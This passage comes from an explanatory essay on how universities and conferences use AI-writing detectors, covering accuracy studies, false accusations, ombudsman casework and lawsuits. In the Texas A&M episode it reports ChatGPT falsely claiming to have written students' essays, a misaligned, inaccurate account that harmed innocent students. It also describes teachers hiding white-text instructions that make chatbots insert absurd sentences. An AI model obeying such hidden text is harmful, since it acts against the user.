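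| 80 to 90% | none | asked for evidence | 123 |

In all, the chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, without review and normally without appeal. They requested evidence by 15 June for another 123, or 12.7%. For each of these, the authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before any AI edits, just after the largest ones, and in its final form. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked its changes. The chairs did not explain why only 77 papers appear under the 90% rule when about 123 scored that high, though they may have listed the others under the next rule.

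The chairs reported the FAccT results only for Pangram's default windows, but their cut-offs apply to scores from 100-word windows, which give Pangram less text to work with. They could have rerun the 159 papers with 100-word windows and reported how many passed each cut-off.

Two of the extra conditions are also weaker evidence than they look. If Pangram misclassifies one paper because of its author's style, it may misclassify the author's other papers too, so a second flagged paper adds little. An author who declares no AI use faces a cut-off of 50%, while one who admits to some use faces 80%. A truthful declaration of no AI use counts against the author only because of the detector's result. Pangram has a low error rate on human papers, so probably very few people were wrongly caught this way, but they had no ordinary appeal.

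Another objection applies even to a detector that never makes mistakes. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, Jessica argued that reviewers mostly care about who had the ideas, while a detector can at best show who wrote the words. She imagined that 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% leave both thinking and writing to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. The detector flags the last two groups alike, so two-thirds of the flagged papers come from authors who did not do the thinking. If rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as passing a bad one, rejecting on the flag alone makes sense only when that share is above two-thirds, and here it is exactly two-thirds. If 25% of authors let AI write up their own ideas, the share falls to 62%, and the flag alone no longer justifies rejection.

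Her percentages are guesses, as she said. Under the chairs' policy, the authors who let AI write up their ideas had broken the rule too, so her argument is more against the rule than against the threshold. One reader of the post objected that an error rate of one in 10,000 is large for someone whose career is at stake. The reader also suspected that detector companies gain from a rate slightly above zero, since worried authors will pay to check their work first.

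Jessica still thought the flood of questionable papers was the bigger danger for now. She made an exception for teaching, where it matters who wrote the words because students learn to think by writing down their ideas themselves. An essay in a writing course is therefore an easier case for a detector than a conference paper, provided the course rules forbid what the student did.

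## Checking a flag before accusing a student

The NeurIPS chairs rejected papers under fixed rules, but suppliers sell plagiarism checkers and AI detectors to universities on the understanding that the software raises a flag and a person decides what it means. That person is a safeguard only if they find out something the software has not reported.

### Reading a similarity report

A careful reader of a similarity report starts with the longest match and works down through the shorter ones before considering the percentage. The report shows the student's passage beside the source, so the reader can check whether the student used quotation marks and named the source. For example, a 1,500-word essay might score 26%, meaning that 390 words match other texts. Correctly cited quotations account for 150 of them, the bibliography for 110 and scattered stock phrases for 50. The remaining 80 words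 come from a website that the student never mentions. Only those 80 words suggest plagiarism, and they would be just as serious in an essay that scored 6%.

PlagTracker gave an original essay a score of 77%, which a reader who skips these steps could take as proof of copying. They could make the same mistake with a 100% match to a student's own earlier draft, which an instructor can recognise by checking who wrote the stored paper.

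Tracing the origin of a passage takes more care, because the matching page may itself be a copy. Suppose a student quotes a government report and cites it, but the checker matches the passage to a blog that copied the same paragraph. A reader who looks only at the name of the matching source sees an uncited blog, but the student's footnote shows that the passage came from the report. A website may also have copied the student. A match proves only that two texts are the same, so Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, goes a little too far in recalling from a decade of building plagiarism checkers that nobody could argue with a matched sentence and a publication date. Still, the reader can settle where the passage came from by looking at documents.

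Staff who treat the percentage as proof of cheating skip these checks. Farrago's *The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation by the University of Melbourne's student magazine, quotes a tutor who would take an essay to the course convenor if Turnitin's report showed 20 or 30%. The tutor was describing early AI investigations but called the document the "similarity report", the name of Turnitin's plagiarism report. The habit of relying on the percentage seems to have carried over from plagiarism checking to AI detection.

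### When no source exists

An AI-detection report gives the reader no source to compare with the student's sentences. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* lists this as one reason the university asked Turnitin to hold the feature back.

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that AI detection is unusable in education because, outside a laboratory, no evidence can conclusively confirm whether AI wrote a flagged essay. They say staff therefore look for features that support the flag and overlook those that don't. Spam filters and medical tests also rely on probabilities, but someone can usually check their results. For example, a person can read a message in the spam folder and see whether it is spam.

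They are right about the danger, but they expect more certainty than universities normally need. By their own account, misconduct cases are decided on the balance of probabilities, and evidence short of proof can still shift that balance. The most readily available evidence is the instructor's own sense that the prose sounds machine-written.

### How well people recognise AI text

Most people are poor at telling AI writing from human writing. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human work. In seven of them, readers judged personal statements, academic manuscripts or essays and were right 58% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI excerpts and 64% of human ones. In another, 60 trainee teachers judging school essays were right 49.9%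 of the time.

Ramos counted only 2 of 24 results on text as clearly better than chance, but based the margin of error on the number of readers rather than the number of judgements they made. Two readers of applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet their result did not count as clearly better than chance because there were only two of them. The review therefore shows that typical readers do badly, but it does not rule out that a few do very well.

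In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested how well people can spot AI writing. They paid freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by AI under the same titles. Four people who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used it for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged 3 or 4%. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated their confidence at 4.03 and the second at 4.39. An instructor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well they can identify AI writing.

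Across five rounds and 300 articles, the majority vote of the five experienced readers made one error, missing an AI article. The rounds included paraphrased text and text rewritten to sound human. Individual readers were much less reliable. One caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest model, and none of the 30 that the team had disguised. Another wrongly flagged 9 of 30 human articles in one round. A lecturer judging alone could be as unreliable as either of these readers.

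The inexperienced readers mistook rare words and a neutral tone for signs of AI, but students learn to use both in academic writing. The experienced readers relied more on particular words that AI overuses, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They were all native English speakers reading professional journalism, and newer models have replaced the ones whose text they read, so their success may not carry over to student essays.

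Isley and colleagues gave 100 real application essays to five admissions officers, who rated each from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". GPTZero had classed half of the essays as AI-written, and the researchers used its labels as the answer key because nobody knew who had actually written the essays. When the researchers compared an essay labeled AI with one labeled human, the officers' ratings put the two in the order GPTZero's labels implied about 70% of the time. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

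GPTZero's result matched the officers' judgment on 67.8% of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale and 70.4% of those they placed on the human side. These shares imply that the officers suspected about 71% of the AI essays and 33% of the human ones. Half of this sample was AI-written. In a course where AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, equally skilled readers would suspect about 71 of the 100 and 300 of the other 900, so only about one suspicion in five would be right.

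Instructors also miss a lot of AI writing when nobody has asked them to look for it. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) describes an experiment at a British university in which Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI answers to five take-home exams. Markers missed 94% of them, and the answers scored on average half a grade boundary above those of real students. An instructor who thinks a flagged essay looks too good may have passed similar unflagged essays throughout the year.

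### Texas and California, 2023

In May 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught agricultural sciences at Texas A&M University–Commerce, copied students' assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them, according to Inside Higher Ed. When it answered yes, he told a class of graduating students that some of them would fail. ChatGPT had no record of its past answers to check, so it generated a plausible reply. Bassett and colleagues note that language models sometimes produce confident but false claims to have written a text.

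Students responded to the accusations with time-stamped Google Docs histories, as The Hill's *Professor attempts to fail students after falsely accusing them of using ChatGPT* reported. Mumm later reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023). Texas A&M University-Commerce said that no students had failed or missed graduation because of the incident, though some had a temporary "incomplete" while Mumm reviewed their work. He cleared several students, and several more chose to write a new assignment. One admitted using ChatGPT in the course, though at other points in the class, according to The Hill. The admission does little to show that the method worked, because a check that accuses nearly everyone will also accuse anyone who did cheat.

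A professor at the University of California, Davis, thought a take-home exam by William Quarterman, a final-year history student, was too general. She ran it through GPTZero, which flagged it, then gave it a zero and referred him for academic dishonesty. He told Tech & Learning, in *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*, that he found out when he looked up his grade. The professor seems to have treated the flag as confirming her impression. But GPTZero then still relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is, so the same general prose may have caused both her suspicion and the flag.

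Mollenkamp (2023) reported in *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple* that the university dropped the accusation after Quarterman produced the log of changes in his Google document, which showed him writing the essay over two or three hours. His family also showed that the detector flagged the Book of Genesis and Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. This was weaker evidence than the log, which concerned the disputed essay itself, because a perplexity detector flags such texts for being famous and a new exam answer is not famous.

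A second Davis student, Louise Stivers, went through the same process that spring after Turnitin flagged a paper of hers. According to Futurism, the university later told her it had early access to an AI detector that was still in testing. The university cleared her too, though the investigation stayed on her record.

Taylor Hahn, who taught communications at Johns Hopkins University, got the same kind of score as the Davis professor that same spring, but he talked to the student before accusing anyone. Turnitin had classed more than 90% of the student's paper as AI-written. Hahn arranged a video call, explained the result and asked to see the student's notes, according to Garcia Mathewson in *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating*. He came away doubting the detector.

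### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University had good written rules almost from the start. Two weeks after Turnitin launched its AI detector, the university told staff that the AI score could serve as an initial flag but not as the sole evidence for an allegation, and that the highlighting in an AI report was less accurate than text matching (Australian Catholic University, 2023). At the end of May, after Turnitin had acknowledged more false positives at low scores, it advised "extreme caution" below 20% and told staff to refer such cases only when they had very strong independent evidence (Australian Catholic University, 2023).

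Australian Catholic University's 2024 guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, required every referral to contain additional evidence. The suggested signs included invented references and quotations, factual errors, slightly off-topic material, very short editing times with no drafts, and no typing errors.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an ABC News investigation, reported that the university's internal documents listed nearly 6,000 referrals for alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Emails and other documents indicated that the university had regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. Turnitin classed 84% of one paramedic student's essay as AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent a copy of the essay, identical to the report but without the highlighting.

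Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, disputed much of this and called the totals "substantially overstated". She said that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case based only on Turnitin's detector. About half of the confirmed breaches, she said, involved unauthorised or undisclosed use of AI. She would not say how many students the university had wrongly accused.

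The 6,000 referrals are therefore not all false accusations. Some had nothing to do with AI, the university confirmed others, and some possibly should not have been in the documents' total. The quarter that the university dismissed may also include students who cheated, since an investigator may drop a case when the evidence is thin.

The two sets of figures are hard to fit together. If 10% of 6,000 referrals had nothing to do with AI, there were 600 such cases. If all 600 led to confirmed breaches and made up half of the total, there were about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Dismissals at a quarter of referrals would add 1,500, leaving 3,300 cases that the university neither confirmed nor dismissed. Some may still have been open or have ended in the milder finding of "poor academic practice", which lecturers there can make themselves. Some AI referrals may have led to findings about something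 else. Or the 90% figure for AI-related referrals may be too high, as Broadley's objection suggests.

Broadley's statement about immediate dismissal is also hard to reconcile with the paramedic student's case, where the student first supplied dozens of pages of evidence. A lecturer could easily meet the formal rule against relying on the score alone by listing a flagged essay's repetition or clean typing as additional evidence, although the detector may have been reacting to the same features. Investigators then asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, which Broadley said they no longer do. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her.

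Australian Catholic University (2025) announced that it would turn the AI score off from 17 March, at first as a pilot, and keep the similarity report. According to the ABC, the university knew of problems with the detector for more than a year before abandoning it.

The University of Melbourne has a similar rule and has faced similar complaints. The university's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* calls it a mistake to assume that high scores automatically lead to allegations. The student union's advocacy service told Farrago that staff had raised many allegations based on the score alone in the months after the 2023 launch, and that training and new policies in 2025 had improved matters. In one recent case, the evidence was a score above 50% and inconsistent referencing. The university made the allegation four months after the student handed in the essay and dropped the case a week after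 the hearing.

### Ranking the other evidence

Two things determine how much a piece of corroborating evidence adds to a flag. The first is how much more often it turns up among students who used AI than among honest students whose work the detector flagged. The second is the strength of the flag itself. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of AI users who show the sign}}{\text{share of honest flagged students who show it}}$$

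In the seminar-like case from the last section, only 2% of papers are AI-written and 63% of flags are right, so the odds that a flagged student used AI are about 1.7 to 1. If 20% of AI users and 0.5% of honest students hand in invented references, finding such references multiplies the odds by 40, to about 69 to 1, or a probability of nearly 99%. If the student instead explains the essay well, and 90% of honest students but only 45% of AI users could do so, the odds halve and the chance that the flag is right falls to 46%. These shares are guesses, but they show why some evidence deserves much more weight than other evidence.

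The instructor should first check for invented references. Searching for a reference's title, authors and journal takes a few minutes, and anyone else can repeat the search. A wrong year or page number is an ordinary slip, so the instructor should look for works that do not exist. Bassett and colleagues call such references suggestive of AI but not conclusive, since a student could make them up unaided. They add that this hardly matters, because inventing sources is misconduct whoever did it. The instructor then no longer needs the detector's result to make the case. If all the references are real, however, that is only weak evidence in the student's favour, because many AI tools now search for real sources.

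The next step is to talk with the student about the essay's content. Quarterman thought that ten minutes with his professor would have spared him most of what followed. John Grady, a high school teacher in Ohio who runs all his students' essays through GPTZero, told Michigan Public (2025) that he uses the result as "a jumping off point" for a conversation. The questions need to be ones that the essay's writer could answer but someone who had only read it might not, such as why the student chose one case study over another or what an early version of the argument looked like.

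Such a talk tests understanding, which is imperfect evidence of authorship. A student who carefully studied an AI-written essay might pass, and a nervous student speaking a second language might stumble over an essay they wrote alone. The talk should also happen soon, because after four months, as in the Melbourne case, an honest student may well have forgotten why a paragraph is there.

Version history is excellent evidence that a student did the work. It cleared Quarterman, and students in Texas offered it too. A missing or sparse history is poor evidence of cheating, because people write in programs that keep no history or paste in a finished draft from another file. The University of Sydney tells its staff that they cannot interpret missing drafts as guilt, and that students must know in advance if they will have to supply them.

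Revision histories may also become less convincing. Goldbach, who sells software that records the writing process, argues that no paraphrasing tool can fake the record of an essay falling apart and being rebuilt over six weeks. But the University of Sydney says that common AI tools can easily generate drafts and revision histories. Even without such a tool, a student can retype a chatbot's answer over an evening. A log of steady typing from the first line to the last is therefore weaker evidence that the student wrote the essay than a log in which the student changed the argument, moved paragraphs and deleted text.

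Comparison with earlier work is even weaker evidence. Students improve, try a new style, or write badly because they are ill, and Bassett and colleagues point out that a suspicious marker will read any change as a sign of AI. If the earlier essays were unsupervised, AI may have written those too. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends combining take-home assignments with writing done in class, so that instructors have a reliable sample for comparison. Even then, a timed paragraph will look rougher than an essay polished for a week. An instructor can reduce the marker's bias by giving a colleague the flagged essay and supervised samples from several students, then asking which student wrote the essay, without revealing who is under suspicion.

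A second detector adds the least of the five. Bassett and colleagues compare it to asking a group of phrenologists for a diagnosis. Schnell gives figures from Liang's 2023 test that show how much the tools' errors had in common. With an average error rate of 61.3% and independent errors, all seven would have agreed on at most

$$0.613^7\approx 3.3\%$$

of the 91 essays, or about three. They agreed on 18. Better detectors make fewer errors, so agreement between two good ones is worth something, but less than the numbers suggest if an unusual style misleads both. Trying one detector after another until one gives a high score is worse than useless. Five tools that each wrongly flag 1% of honest work, with independent errors, would between them flag nearly 5%.

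The weakest evidence is the informal signs that staff share with each other, such as dashes, lists, words like "delve", or a resemblance to a chatbot's answer to the same question. All of these appear in human writing too, and two people answering one narrow question will often produce the same structure. Some teachers hide an instruction in white text in the assignment, so that a student who pastes it all into a chatbot gets an essay with an absurd sentence in it. This evidence is independent of the detector, but the method relies on deceiving students, which Bassett and colleagues object to, and a blind student's screen reader might read the hidden instruction aloud as part of the task.

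Bassett and colleagues rightly argue that confessions don't validate a detector, because a student may confess under pressure and one correct accusation doesn't make the tool reliable. But a student who freely explains which tool wrote which paragraph has still given good evidence about that essay.

Markers may not have time for all these checks. The Melbourne tutor said that the university pays for 30 minutes per essay, and that seriously investigating whether AI wrote one takes about two hours. Under the middling assumptions in the last section, the detector at Washington State University would have produced about 14,000 flags in one semester. At two hours each, investigating them would take 28,000 hours, or about 47 people working full time for fifteen weeks. Searching for the references and talking to the student should come first, because they take much less than two hours and give the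 strongest evidence.

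## Burden of proof, disclosure and appeal

If an instructor has checked a flag and still believes that AI wrote the essay, people who have not yet made up their minds should decide the case. Many universities use their existing plagiarism procedures for AI cases, but those procedures suit cases where everyone can compare the essay with its source. When there is no source, more depends on what the university shows the student before the decision and on who makes it.

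In England and Wales, an independent ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), hears students' complaints about their universities. The OIA set out its standards for AI cases in its *Casework note* of July 2025, which it published with six case summaries, all titled *AI and academic misconduct*. In five of the six cases, a university had found the student guilty of misconduct. The OIA upheld two of these five complaints, partly upheld a third, settled a fourth and rejected the fifth. Six cases are too few to show how often universities get such cases wrong. The OIA said it received few complaints about AI, possibly because many universities respond to a first offence with teaching instead of a heavy penalty.

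### Who has to prove what

According to the OIA, the university must prove that the student broke the rules. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, so the panel must find misconduct more likely than not.

Even a good detector's flag may not meet that standard on its own. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest work can be right in about 90% of its flags, which is well above half. But that share describes all the flagged papers together, and it may be much lower in this student's course or among people who write as this student does. If the panel found every flagged student guilty, that would include every honest student the detector had misread, whatever they said in their defence. In effect, students would have to prove their innocence against a number they could not examine.

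Washington State University does not allow a case to rest on a detector result alone, but instructors brought such cases anyway. Davis reported that between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the AI cases before the university's Academic Integrity Hearing Boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector result was the only evidence. Some of these students may have cheated, since a board that applies the burden of proof properly will also clear guilty students if nobody has gathered the evidence. Davis did not give the number of cases or the outcome of the other two-thirds.

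The boards followed the rule, but only after each student had been accused and had a hearing. Davis described growing distress and anger among students over accusations based on false positives. An official who read each referral as it arrived could have returned the cases based only on a detector score to the instructor within a day. Australian Catholic University also had a rule against relying on the score alone, and the weak point there was also the referral.

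### What the student needs to see

The OIA expects a university to tell the student in writing which assessment rule they may have broken and why it thinks so. It also considers it good practice to say whether the suspicion covers all or part of the submission and what in the work prompted it. A student accused of copying from a website can usually guess all this from the similarity report, but a student accused of using AI often can't, because the course may allow some uses and forbid others. Someone who used Grammarly on every paragraph needs to know whether they are accused of having a chatbot write the essay or of relying too heavily on Grammarly.

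Universities should also share all relevant evidence before any meeting, including detector reports. Because an AI-detection report doesn't point to a source, the student mainly needs the other material the panel will rely on. If that includes data stored in a file, such as editing times, the OIA says the university should explain what it thinks the data shows and let the student reply. If it includes the student's earlier essays, the university should say which ones, so the student can explain why they wrote differently.

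In one of the two complaints that the OIA upheld, a university had accused an autistic student of including large sections of AI text in an essay. The student had anxiety and depression, had recently suffered a bereavement and could not face a panel, so they sent a written account of their planning and notes. The panel compared the essay with other examples of the student's work and gave it zero, with any reassessment capped at a pass. The OIA accepted that the panel had engaged with the essay and had not relied only on the detector. But the university had not shared some of the evidence for the comparison, so the student had no fair chance to comment on it. The panel also had not properly considered the planning notes.

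This student had also told the university that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, and that staff had agreed then that no AI was involved. Because a detector tends to wrongly flag the same writers repeatedly, the second flag deserved less weight than a first one would have.

### The oral examination

Some universities test a suspected student in a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work. The OIA allows this, but says the student should know that the questions will be about the content, and examiners should consider how long ago the student finished the work. Students should also have a chance to explain how they prepared it, because a student can know the subject without having written the essay.

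The university in the second upheld complaint got most of this wrong. It called an international student to a viva because Turnitin had classed substantial amounts of their coursework as AI-written, without first sharing any of its evidence. The examiners decided that the student did not understand the work well enough to have written it, and gave a mark of zero. The student replied that a lot of time had passed, and that they had used Grammarly believing the rules allowed this for people writing in a second language. The OIA found that the university had relied only on the viva and never asked how the student worked on the assignment. The university had also skipped a step in its own procedures that entitled the student to offer mitigation in writing or discuss the allegation in person.

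A good record of the viva can matter as much as the questions. Another university told an international student that they had admitted in their viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The OIA read the full transcript and found no such admission, only the student's statement that they used Google to find synonyms. The panel had also not asked for notes and drafts, although its procedures committed it to doing so, and the OIA could not tell what evidence had persuaded the panel that the student used AI. The OIA let stand the panel's second finding, that the student had colluded with someone else, because the evidence showed that an outside person had given more help than the university's proofreading policy allowed. The OIA could check that help against the policy itself.

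The student whose complaint the OIA rejected had volunteered in a viva that AI helped write their dissertation. The university required students to declare such help on a form, and this student had not. The student complained that they got no credit for their honesty or for the effort they had put into the work. The OIA considered a mark of zero proportionate. The panel had weighed the viva, the student's draft notes and their written and in-person replies, and an earlier misconduct process had drawn the student's attention to the policy. The OIA did not mention a detector in its account of the case.

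### Reasons

The OIA says panels should give clear reasons for their findings and explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough. Clear reasons are needed even more in AI cases, because the panel has to explain how several uncertain signs together support its finding, whereas a plagiarism panel can give its main reason by printing two passages side by side.

In the settled complaint, Turnitin had classed much of a postgraduate's essay as AI-written, and some of the references seemed to be invented, which is normally among the strongest evidence a university can find. The student said they had recorded the references wrongly because there were so many, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university still failed the student for the module, placing heavy weight on the false references. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it found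 the student's evidence unpersuasive. The university admitted that its decision lacked detail and offered to reconsider the case.

A panel could compare each disputed reference with the source the student says they meant. A wrong year or garbled title is consistent with the student's account, but being able to offer only a source on a different subject is not. If the panel records these comparisons, whoever hears an appeal can check each one.

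### Newby v Adelphi University

A New York court examined several of these steps together in January 2026. Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University in August 2024 and joined its support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. That November he handed in a world history essay that a tutor from the programme had helped him with. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero after Turnitin returned an AI score of 100%.

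According to Marber (2026) in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Oelze met Newby on 20 November and asked whether he had used Grammarly to write the essay. Newby said that he had denied it, while Oelze said that Newby had denied using AI but admitted using Grammarly. Oelze reported him for misconduct the same day. Newby also sent written objections that day, with results from two other detectors that his parents had tried, Grammarly's own and ZeroGPT. Both gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written.

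On 3 December Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer, sent Newby a notice that Oelze had "found you responsible". Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for courses. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to make its own decision, but it seemed that the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and had not written the essay with AI. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who turned him down two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence good enough.

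So the professor thought he had passed on a suspicion for others to judge, but the office treated his report as the judgement. Newby sued in July 2025 through a New York procedure for challenging decisions by public bodies and institutions. Marber annulled the finding and the refusal of the appeal, and ordered Adelphi to clear his record.

Marber gave four grounds. First, Oelze's email "undermines both the strength and substance" of the charge, so the decisions based on that charge had no valid basis. Second, Adelphi's code of conduct entitled students to an adviser of their choice, and Newby had none. Third, Lacombe had failed to consider the two contrary detector results, although the code entitled students to a meaningful opportunity to be heard. Fourth, Lacombe had decided both the case and the appeal, which made the right of appeal meaningless. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic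 integrity code, which gave a right of appeal, applied. Marber held that the code of conduct also covered plagiarism allegations. A university with two codes should therefore assume that students can claim the rights in both.

The email is the weakest of the four grounds. Oelze objected to the process but did not withdraw his opinion that AI had written the essay. His sentence saying the essay was not written with AI was a suggestion for what Newby should say. It can be read as a change of mind, as Newby's lawyers do, but it doesn't have to be. The other three grounds do not depend on the email.

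Marber did not decide whether Turnitin's score was right, whether AI wrote the essay, or whether a university may use a detector. Adelphi could have lost in the same way even if the tool had been perfectly accurate. Marber criticized Lacombe for ignoring the contrary results, but a panel that considered them might reasonably have given them little weight. If a detector misses half of all AI texts, a clean result from it only halves the odds that AI wrote the essay.

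In the last of the OIA's six cases, a university did that weighing when the work in question was a marker's. An MBA student complained after running the marker's feedback on their dissertation through a detector, which classed part of it as AI-generated. The university answered that such tools were not conclusive and that the tone of the feedback did not change between the parts. The OIA thought it reasonable to trust the marker's account over the detector. Universities that make this argument for their staff will find it hard to reject when students make it.

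Coverage of both sets of decisions can mislead on this point. The law firm Steptoe wrote in *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* that the court had rejected Adelphi's finding that the student plagiarised. That is true, but a reader could take it to mean that the court had decided who wrote the essay. Steptoe also referred to a misconduct hearing, while Marber described only a meeting with the professor and an exchange of written messages. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) focused on the software, although the OIA had decided the complaints largely on disclosure and reasons.

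### Why universities usually win in court

Marber also set out a rule that normally favours universities. Courts give private institutions broad discretion over discipline and ask only whether they acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow their own rules. Marber traced this rule to earlier New York decisions, including one from 1999 about Cornell University.

Judges deferred to universities on plagiarism long before anyone used software to find it. In 1982 a New Jersey appeal court upheld Princeton University's decision to withhold Gabrielle Napolitano's degree for a year because she had plagiarised a paper for a Spanish literature course. She said she had not meant to cheat, and the judges left that question to Princeton. Deferring to the university was fairly safe in her case, because anyone could compare her paper with the book she had drawn on. A court that defers to a panel's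 inference that AI wrote an answer may be accepting a judgement that nobody can check in this way.

The University of Minnesota has won the most serious of the AI cases so far. Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour qualifying exam in August 2024 that allowed class materials but not AI. The four faculty members who graded it thought his answers were unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. They put the questions to ChatGPT and found examples and phrasing nearly identical to his, including several exact matches, according to *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) by LCW, a law firm that advises schools.

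Yang denied the charge in a 35-page reply. The university offered to resolve the case informally by expelling him, but he chose a formal hearing. An advocate represented him before a panel of five faculty members and students, and both sides cross-examined witnesses. The panel found against him unanimously and expelled him, and a vice provost rejected his appeal. Yang, an international student, lost his legal right to stay in the United States as a result.

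Yang then sued repeatedly. On 31 October 2025, a federal judge dismissed his claim for over $4 million without prejudice, leaving open the possibility of another suit. The judge held that Yang had received due process through notice, an advocate, a hearing and an appeal, and that courts should interfere only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" cases. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*). Some of his other suits were still open later that month. In a separate complaint under the state's data law, Yang alleged that the hearing record contained false statements and asked for fines and a referral for criminal charges (State of Minnesota, *Haishan Yang vs University of Minnesota*).

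The university showed the Minnesota panel an AI-probability score over Yang's objection, but the panel did not rely on it. The panel accepted that the graders could recognise AI writing, and also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. The appeal court asked only whether this was substantial evidence. It did not test how well the graders could recognise AI writing, and most lecturers are poor at it. The matching phrases were better evidence, because a panel can compare them with the student's answer.

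A match between a student's answer and a chatbot's differs from a match with a book, because the chatbot's text did not exist until a professor asked for it, and the professor could have asked many times. The university should give the student all the prompts and answers, including the answers that did not match, so that the student can check the evidence. It should also compare the chatbot's answers with those of the other students who took the exam. If theirs share as many phrases with the chatbot's, the match is weak evidence that the student used one.

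Yang's advocate tried to generate fresh ChatGPT answers during the hearing, and the chair stopped the demonstration because the committee "does not create new evidence". That rule is fair if the student receives the university's material early enough to run tests before the hearing. Yang complained that he received a link to some of it only at the end of the hearing. The appeal court replied that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months.

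### Yale and Michigan

A case against Yale University raises a harder question about the burden of proof. Thierry Rignol, an executive MBA student, took a four-hour open-book exam in spring 2024, with internet use forbidden. A teaching assistant noticed that his answers ran to 30 pages, while almost all the others were under 20. A professor ran his answers through GPTZero, which rated several as likely AI-written, and found that at least one overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answer. Rignol had also done relatively badly on the question where AI was least useful, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026).

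Students had submitted their exams as PDFs, and the chair of the school's Honor Committee wanted Rignol's original file. On 30 July an administrator asked him for the "word version". Yale sent several reminders in August, and at some point Rignol said he was confused about what it wanted and why. At his hearing on 8 November he explained that he had no Word file because he had written the exam in Apple Pages. He supplied the Pages file within an hour. The committee asked him to return that day with his laptop, and he proposed coming the following week instead. That evening the committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI.

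Yale's position is reasonable up to a point. According to the ruling, quoted in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline* (2025), the chair told the court that no other student had declined to produce documents in ten years. At a hearing, a judge also asked why a cooperative professional would not simply have replied that he used Pages. Yale also asked for a file that must once have existed, which is fairer than expecting drafts that a student may never have made.

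But the committee gave him an F in the course for cheating and a heavier penalty for his response to the investigation. Rignol argues that such a penalty pushes accused students towards false confessions. That incentive exists if students expect a lighter penalty for a false confession than for failing to satisfy investigators. Yale could have avoided much of the dispute by asking for the original file, whatever program he had used, and stating in the same letter what would happen if he did not send it.

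No court has yet decided whether Yale treated Rignol fairly. In May 2025 Judge Sarah Russell refused to order Yale to readmit him in time to graduate with his class, because he had not shown harm that money could not repair later, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* (2025). Steele's *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit* (2025) reports that the judge paused the exchange of evidence that November while considering Yale's request to dismiss the suit. By August 2026 Rignol was on his third amended complaint, with 13 claims and no trial expected soon. He also alleges that Yale's own policies ruled out GPTZero because it wrongly flags too many non-native English speakers, so the case could eventually produce a ruling on a university's use of a detector.

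The University of Michigan suit is at an earlier stage. A student sued in February 2026 after the university put her on disciplinary probation for using AI in course papers and required her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She has generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and argues that staff could mistake writing traits connected with her disabilities for signs of AI use. Her claims rest on disability law and due process. Reason reported that on 28 July Judge Laurie Michelson refused to let her sue under a pseudonym but decided nothing else about her case.

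Her disability argument may be harder for courts to avoid than a general attack on detectors. A court can defer to a university's academic judgement and still ask whether it discriminated. The OIA tells universities to consider whether their assumptions about AI use could be biased against the writing style of disabled students or people writing in a second language. It found that the university in the collusion case had not considered possible bias against second-language writers.

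### An appeal that can change the result

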